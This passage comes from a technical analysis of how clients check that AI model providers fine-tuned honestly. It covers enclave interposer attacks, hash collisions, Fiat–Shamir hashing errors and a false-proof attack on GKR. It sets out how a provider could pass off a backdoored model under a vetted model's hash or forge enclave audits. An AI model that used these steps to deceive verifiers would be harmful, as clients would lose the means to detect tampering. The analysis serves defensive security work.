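The mode should give little protection against TEE.fail, whose interposer only reads data. An authentication code reveals changes to the data but does not stop the same data from producing the same ciphertext. Intel rates confidentiality against physical attacks as partial in both modes.

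Cryptographic integrity may not stop every DDRop attack. The Hacker News reports that the researchers showed two of their results, reading a victim's memory and switching on debug mode, only in the default logical integrity mode. It does not report the same limit for overwriting the launch measurement, which would let a provider disguise a false checking program. Intel describes an integrity code that covers the data and its address but not the time of writing. If an interposer drops a write, the old data and its old code can both stay in memory and still match, so Intel promises no protection against physical replay in either mode. A client should ask for cryptographic integrity but should not rely on it to stop forged measurements.

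Removing the weakness these attacks share would require memory encryption that produces different ciphertext on each write and guarantees freshness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption engine in current processors with a microcode update, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

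## Attacks on hashes, signatures and proofs that the threat models exclude

Jin and colleagues also exclude attacks on cryptographic hash functions from AFTUNE's threat model. The same sentence excludes attacks on enclaves, although hash functions and enclaves have very different security records. The client sees only the 32-byte hashes of the provider's files, so its conclusions depend on nobody being able to find a second file that matches a given hash.

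### What a provider would gain from a broken hash

Many files share each hash, because there are more possible files than 256-bit strings. A hash function is secure if nobody can find such files in practice. Cryptographers distinguish three tasks that should be infeasible.

A collision is any pair of different files with the same hash. To exploit one, the provider has to prepare both files before it publishes the hash. It could build a good base model and a backdoored one with the same hash, let outside testers examine the good one, and train one client's model from the backdoored one. The client's check against the published hash would still pass.

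Collisions would also let the provider edit the parameters between two training blocks. Normally, mismatched hashes would expose the edit. With a colliding pair, the provider could load the correct parameters when the client checks the earlier block and the edited ones when the client checks the later block. Both checks would pass, so the client would miss the edit even if it checked every block. The provider can search for such a pair by varying the last digits of both files, which the numerical tolerance allows.

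A second preimage is a different file with the same hash as a given file. With one, a provider could replace a model it had already published honestly, and so could an intruder who had no part in the publication.

A preimage is a file that has a given hash. A provider that could find preimages could send random strings as its commitments, wait for the client to choose blocks, and then compute only those blocks. The preimages it found would also need to contain values that pass the numerical comparison. A client that could find preimages would not learn the weights this way, because countless files have the same hash and the one it found would almost certainly not be the provider's.

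A generic attack tries one file after another without exploiting any weakness in the hash function. A 16-bit hash has 65,536 possible values, so matching one particular hash would take about 65,000 tries. A collision would take only about 300, because each new file can match any earlier one. For a 256-bit hash, a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ tries and a preimage or second preimage about 2²⁵⁶. At 10²¹ hashes per second, roughly the combined rate of the world's Bitcoin miners, 2¹²⁸ tries would take about 11 billion years.

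Nobody appears to have published a practical attack on SHA-256 or BLAKE3, the two functions that Jin and colleagues name. SHA-256 dates from 2001. In 2024, cryptanalysts produced a practical collision for a version cut from 64 steps to 31. BLAKE3, AFTUNE's default, dates from 2020 and has had less scrutiny. Its designers reduced the 10 rounds of its predecessor, BLAKE2s, to 7 for speed, and they claim a security level of 2¹²⁸ for all three tasks. That is ample, but a client that wants a function with a longer record of scrutiny can ask for SHA-256.

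### What the parallel hash has to fix

AFTUNE's parallel hash flattens each array into one long row before it hashes the chunks and then the list of chunk hashes. Suppose a provider found two different arrays with the same final hash. If their lists of chunk hashes differ, the two lists form a collision in the underlying function. If the lists are identical, at least one chunk differs while its hash does not, which is also a collision. The parallel hash is therefore as hard to break as the function it uses, provided that both sides interpret the bytes in the same way. They have to agree on:

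- Chunk size. Jin and colleagues used 3,072 numbers for Llama and 4,096 for Qwen. The same array cut differently gets a different hash, so an honest provider could fail a check, and a dishonest one could blame a real mismatch on the setting.
- Order. A GPU may finish the chunks in any order, but the program must list their hashes by position. If it sorted them or added them together, the provider could rearrange chunks without changing the result.
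- Shape. The row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 can come from a matrix with two rows or with three. Even for a square matrix, reading the row by columns gives a different matrix of the same size.
- Number format. The same 16 bits (3F80 in hexadecimal) mean 1 in bfloat16 and 1.875 in float16.
- Length. An array of a million numbers fills 325 chunks of 3,072 and leaves 1,600 numbers for the last one. If the program pads that chunk with zeros, an array with up to 1,472 extra zeros at the end has the same hash.

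A programmer might skip the second stage when an array fits in one chunk, but this would create another ambiguity. The list of chunk hashes from a large array is itself a short string of bytes, so a provider could present it as a small array with the same hash as the large one.

The enclave knows the correct shapes from the model's architecture and can reject files that do not fit. A safer design would also include a description *d* in the hash:

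H(*d* ‖ *h*₀ ‖ *h*₁ ‖ … ‖ *h*ₘ₋₁)

Here *d* would contain the job, layer, step, kind of array, shape, number format, length and chunk size. Each item needs a fixed width, because otherwise "layer 1, step 12" and "layer 11, step 2" could both be encoded as "112". Including *d* would also stop the provider from using a genuine hash in the wrong place. For the base model, the job field would have to stay empty so that every client gets the same hash.

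### Sound functions, careless use

Like most failures in practice, these ambiguities do not depend on breaking the hash function, so a claim that nobody has broken SHA-256 does not rule them out.

Signatures fail when somebody steals the key. A thief with a provider's signing key could publish a false base-model hash in the provider's name. The provider could also falsely claim a theft in order to disown a hash it regrets. A public log helps in both cases, because it shows which signatures existed before the reported theft. (A stolen attestation key does more damage, since it lets the thief forge the audit itself.)

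A large quantum computer could break the signature schemes in common use by calculating the private key from the public one, which would affect every machine at once. No such computer is known to exist, and the US standards agency NIST approved replacement signature schemes in 2024. SHA-256 does not share this weakness, because the best known quantum attack on a 256-bit hash would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a preimage.

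A commitment can also reveal data that is easy to guess, as in the earlier "yes" and "no" example. Suppose a clinic's prompts differ only in a nine-digit patient number, and the provider posts the hashes of the model's inputs in a public log. An outsider who knows the wording could hash all billion possible prompts within hours and find the patient number. AFTUNE's formula hashes only the values, so it would need the same remedy, a random number in each hash that only the client and the enclave learn.

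The polynomial commitments of Baser and colleagues depend on a different kind of secret. In the earlier example, *f*(*X*) = 2*X* + 3 equals 5 at *X* = 1, so a provider that claims 6 has no valid quotient. But if the provider learns that the secret point is 2, where *f* equals 7, it needs only a number *q* for which 7 − 6 = *q* × (2 − 1). It submits *q* = 1, and the false claim passes. Whoever runs the setup must therefore destroy the secret afterwards.

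### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

Many proofs begin as interactive protocols in which the verifier sends random challenges. In GOAT's matrix test, which compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, the challenge is the random vector *r*, and the provider must commit to its claimed product *C* before it learns *r*.

A proof that anyone can check later has no live client to pick *r*. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed deriving such values from a hash instead, for example *r* = H(*A* ‖ *B* ‖ *C*). Changing *C* also changes *r*, so the provider cannot easily tailor *C* to *r*.

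The method fails if the program leaves *C* out of the hash, because the provider can then know *r* before choosing *C*. Suppose the correct first row of *C* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 2). The correct result is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11, but the provider can submit the false row (5, 3), which also gives 11.

Sheoran and Wik, in *Unfaithful claims*, found this type of error in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In each, values that the provider supplied affected a verification equation but did not go into the hash first. Where the equation had the form *αV* + *β* = *t*, the attacker could simply solve it for the false value:

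*V* = (*t* − *β*) / *α*

The attack made it possible to prove false statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. The developers fixed the errors between October 2025 and March 2026. Trail of Bits had reported similar errors in several systems in 2022 under the name Frozen Heart. Sheoran and Wik think the mistake recurs partly because academic papers describe the conversation between prover and verifier but leave programmers to work out what to hash. The draft specification *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026) sets out how to encode the messages and feed them to the hash function.

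The transformation is also unsuitable for choosing which blocks AFTUNE checks. If a hash of the commitments determined the sample, the provider could calculate the sample before sending anything. It could then change the last digit of some recorded number and hash again until the sample contained no corrupt blocks. If each sample had a 95 percent chance of exposing the fraud, the provider would need about 20 attempts on average. Proof systems avoid this problem by making each attempt extremely unlikely to succeed.

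### A false proof from standard components

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transformation usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a truly random output for each new input. Real hash functions are fixed programs that anyone can run. Cryptographers already knew that this difference could allow proofs of false statements, but only in protocols they had designed to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard protocol that developers have used in practice.

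The protocol is based on GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. It represents a computation as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications, and checks it layer by layer. The prover commits to the input but not to all the intermediate values. In outline, the attack works because of how the verifier checks the output:

1. For a circuit with outputs *y*₀ and *y*₁, the verifier does not check each output separately. It draws a random number *γ* and checks the combination (1 − *γ*)*y*₀ + *γy*₁.
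2. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, *γ* comes from a hash. The attacker designs a circuit that computes the same hash and therefore obtains *γ* itself.
3. The circuit outputs *γ* and *γ* − 1, which can never both be zero.
4. The attacker claims that both outputs are zero, so the verifier expects the combination to be zero. The true outputs give (1 − *γ*)*γ* + *γ*(*γ* − 1), which is also zero.

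If *γ* is 5, for example, the outputs are 5 and 4, and −4 × 5 + 5 × 4 = 0. A live verifier would expose the false claim by drawing a number that the circuit could not predict. If it drew 7, the combination would be −6 × 5 + 7 × 4 = −2, not 0.

The attack works for every choice of hash function, so replacing SHA-256 with another function would not help. Khovratovich and colleagues also extended it to any circuit and any false output, by building a second circuit that computes the same function but for which the verifier accepts a proof of that output. A provider that writes the circuit for its own secret model could in principle hide such a mechanism in it. Testing the model's answers would not reveal the mechanism, so somebody would have to review the circuit.

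In the practical form of the attack, the attacker designs the circuit for a particular hash function, and the circuit must be deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment. Versions that do not depend on a particular hash function need a very deep circuit or extra assumptions. The researchers suggest keeping the circuit too simple to compute the hash, for instance by making the prover commit to some intermediate values. They know of no attack on protocols protected this way but leave open whether such protocols are secure.

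### How cryptographers responded

Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the paper it discusses exciting in theory but expected no practical attacks, because the situations the paper covers are still highly contrived. He added that the result rules out a general proof of security for the Fiat-Shamir transformation. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) described a glaring security issue for blockchains. The cryptographer Eylon Yogev said in the article, as quoted in Hasnain's post of the same title, that he believed attackers could easily use the method to steal money.

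Schneier seems closer to the truth for an AI client whose provider uses a published, independently reviewed circuit, because such a circuit doesn't need to compute the proof system's own hash function. Yogev's concern matters more if the provider supplies a secret circuit. Expander, one of the systems with the simpler hashing error, illustrates that this error is the more immediate risk. A reader commented under Schneier's post that Expander's developer, Polyhedra, had added protection against the 2025 attack. But Expander still had the simpler error until January 2026.

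In an interview with *Communications of the ACM* that predates the attack, Yael Kalai said that she and three colleagues had proved the transformation sound for GKR under standard assumptions. The attack and the proof seem compatible, because Khovratovich and colleagues fix the hash function first and then build a circuit that can compute it. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) works toward a version that is secure with real hash functions.

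For now, designers often leave the question out of their claims. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves its results only for a live verifier that asks truly random questions, and makes no claim about the version its software runs. Allen and colleagues write that, under standard assumptions, an attacker has only a negligible chance of forging cryptographic certificates of computation. A client should ask whether those assumptions include a random oracle. AFTUNE does not use such proofs, so the attack does not affect it.

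### Two exclusions with different records

A client has much more reason to accept the exclusion of hash failures than that of enclave failures. The table adds proofs for comparison.

| Assumption | How it has failed | How a client might notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hash function | Practical collisions in MD5 and SHA-1; none known in SHA-256 or BLAKE3 | Two different files with the same hash | A new function, and new hashes for stored files |
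| Sound proof without a live verifier | The 2025 attack on a GKR-based protocol; hashing errors in at least six systems | Review of the circuit and the verifier's code | Corrected software and new proofs |
| Secure enclave | At least seven attacks disclosed since the start of 2025 | Often not at all, because a forged report looks genuine | Firmware for software flaws, new hardware for many physical ones |

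Practical attacks on hash functions have usually come years after the first published weaknesses. Researchers described a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005, but the first public collision came in 2017 and took about 2⁶³ computations, so careful users had time to move to SHA-256. But some Microsoft certificates still relied on MD5 years after its first public collisions appeared in 2004. The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to pass as Microsoft software. The collision technique was not public, which suggests that a well-funded attacker may be ahead of published research.

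A practical collision attack would not break commitments made before its discovery. To exploit a collision, the provider must have both files when it commits, so a method discovered in 2030 could not help a provider that sent its hashes in 2026. Only a second-preimage attack would threaten those hashes, and nobody has published a practical one even for MD5. Before such an attack appears, the client could have an enclave check each stored file against its old hash and produce a new hash with a stronger function. This requires a trustworthy enclave and a provider that has kept the files.

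Enclave failures cannot be handled by an orderly replacement, because a client cannot tell afterwards which past verdicts were genuine. A provider that wanted to cheat would also choose a cheap interposer over finding a SHA-256 collision, which is beyond all the computers in the world. Clients should therefore spend most of their effort on where the enclave runs, and review how the software uses its hashes before examining the hash function itself.
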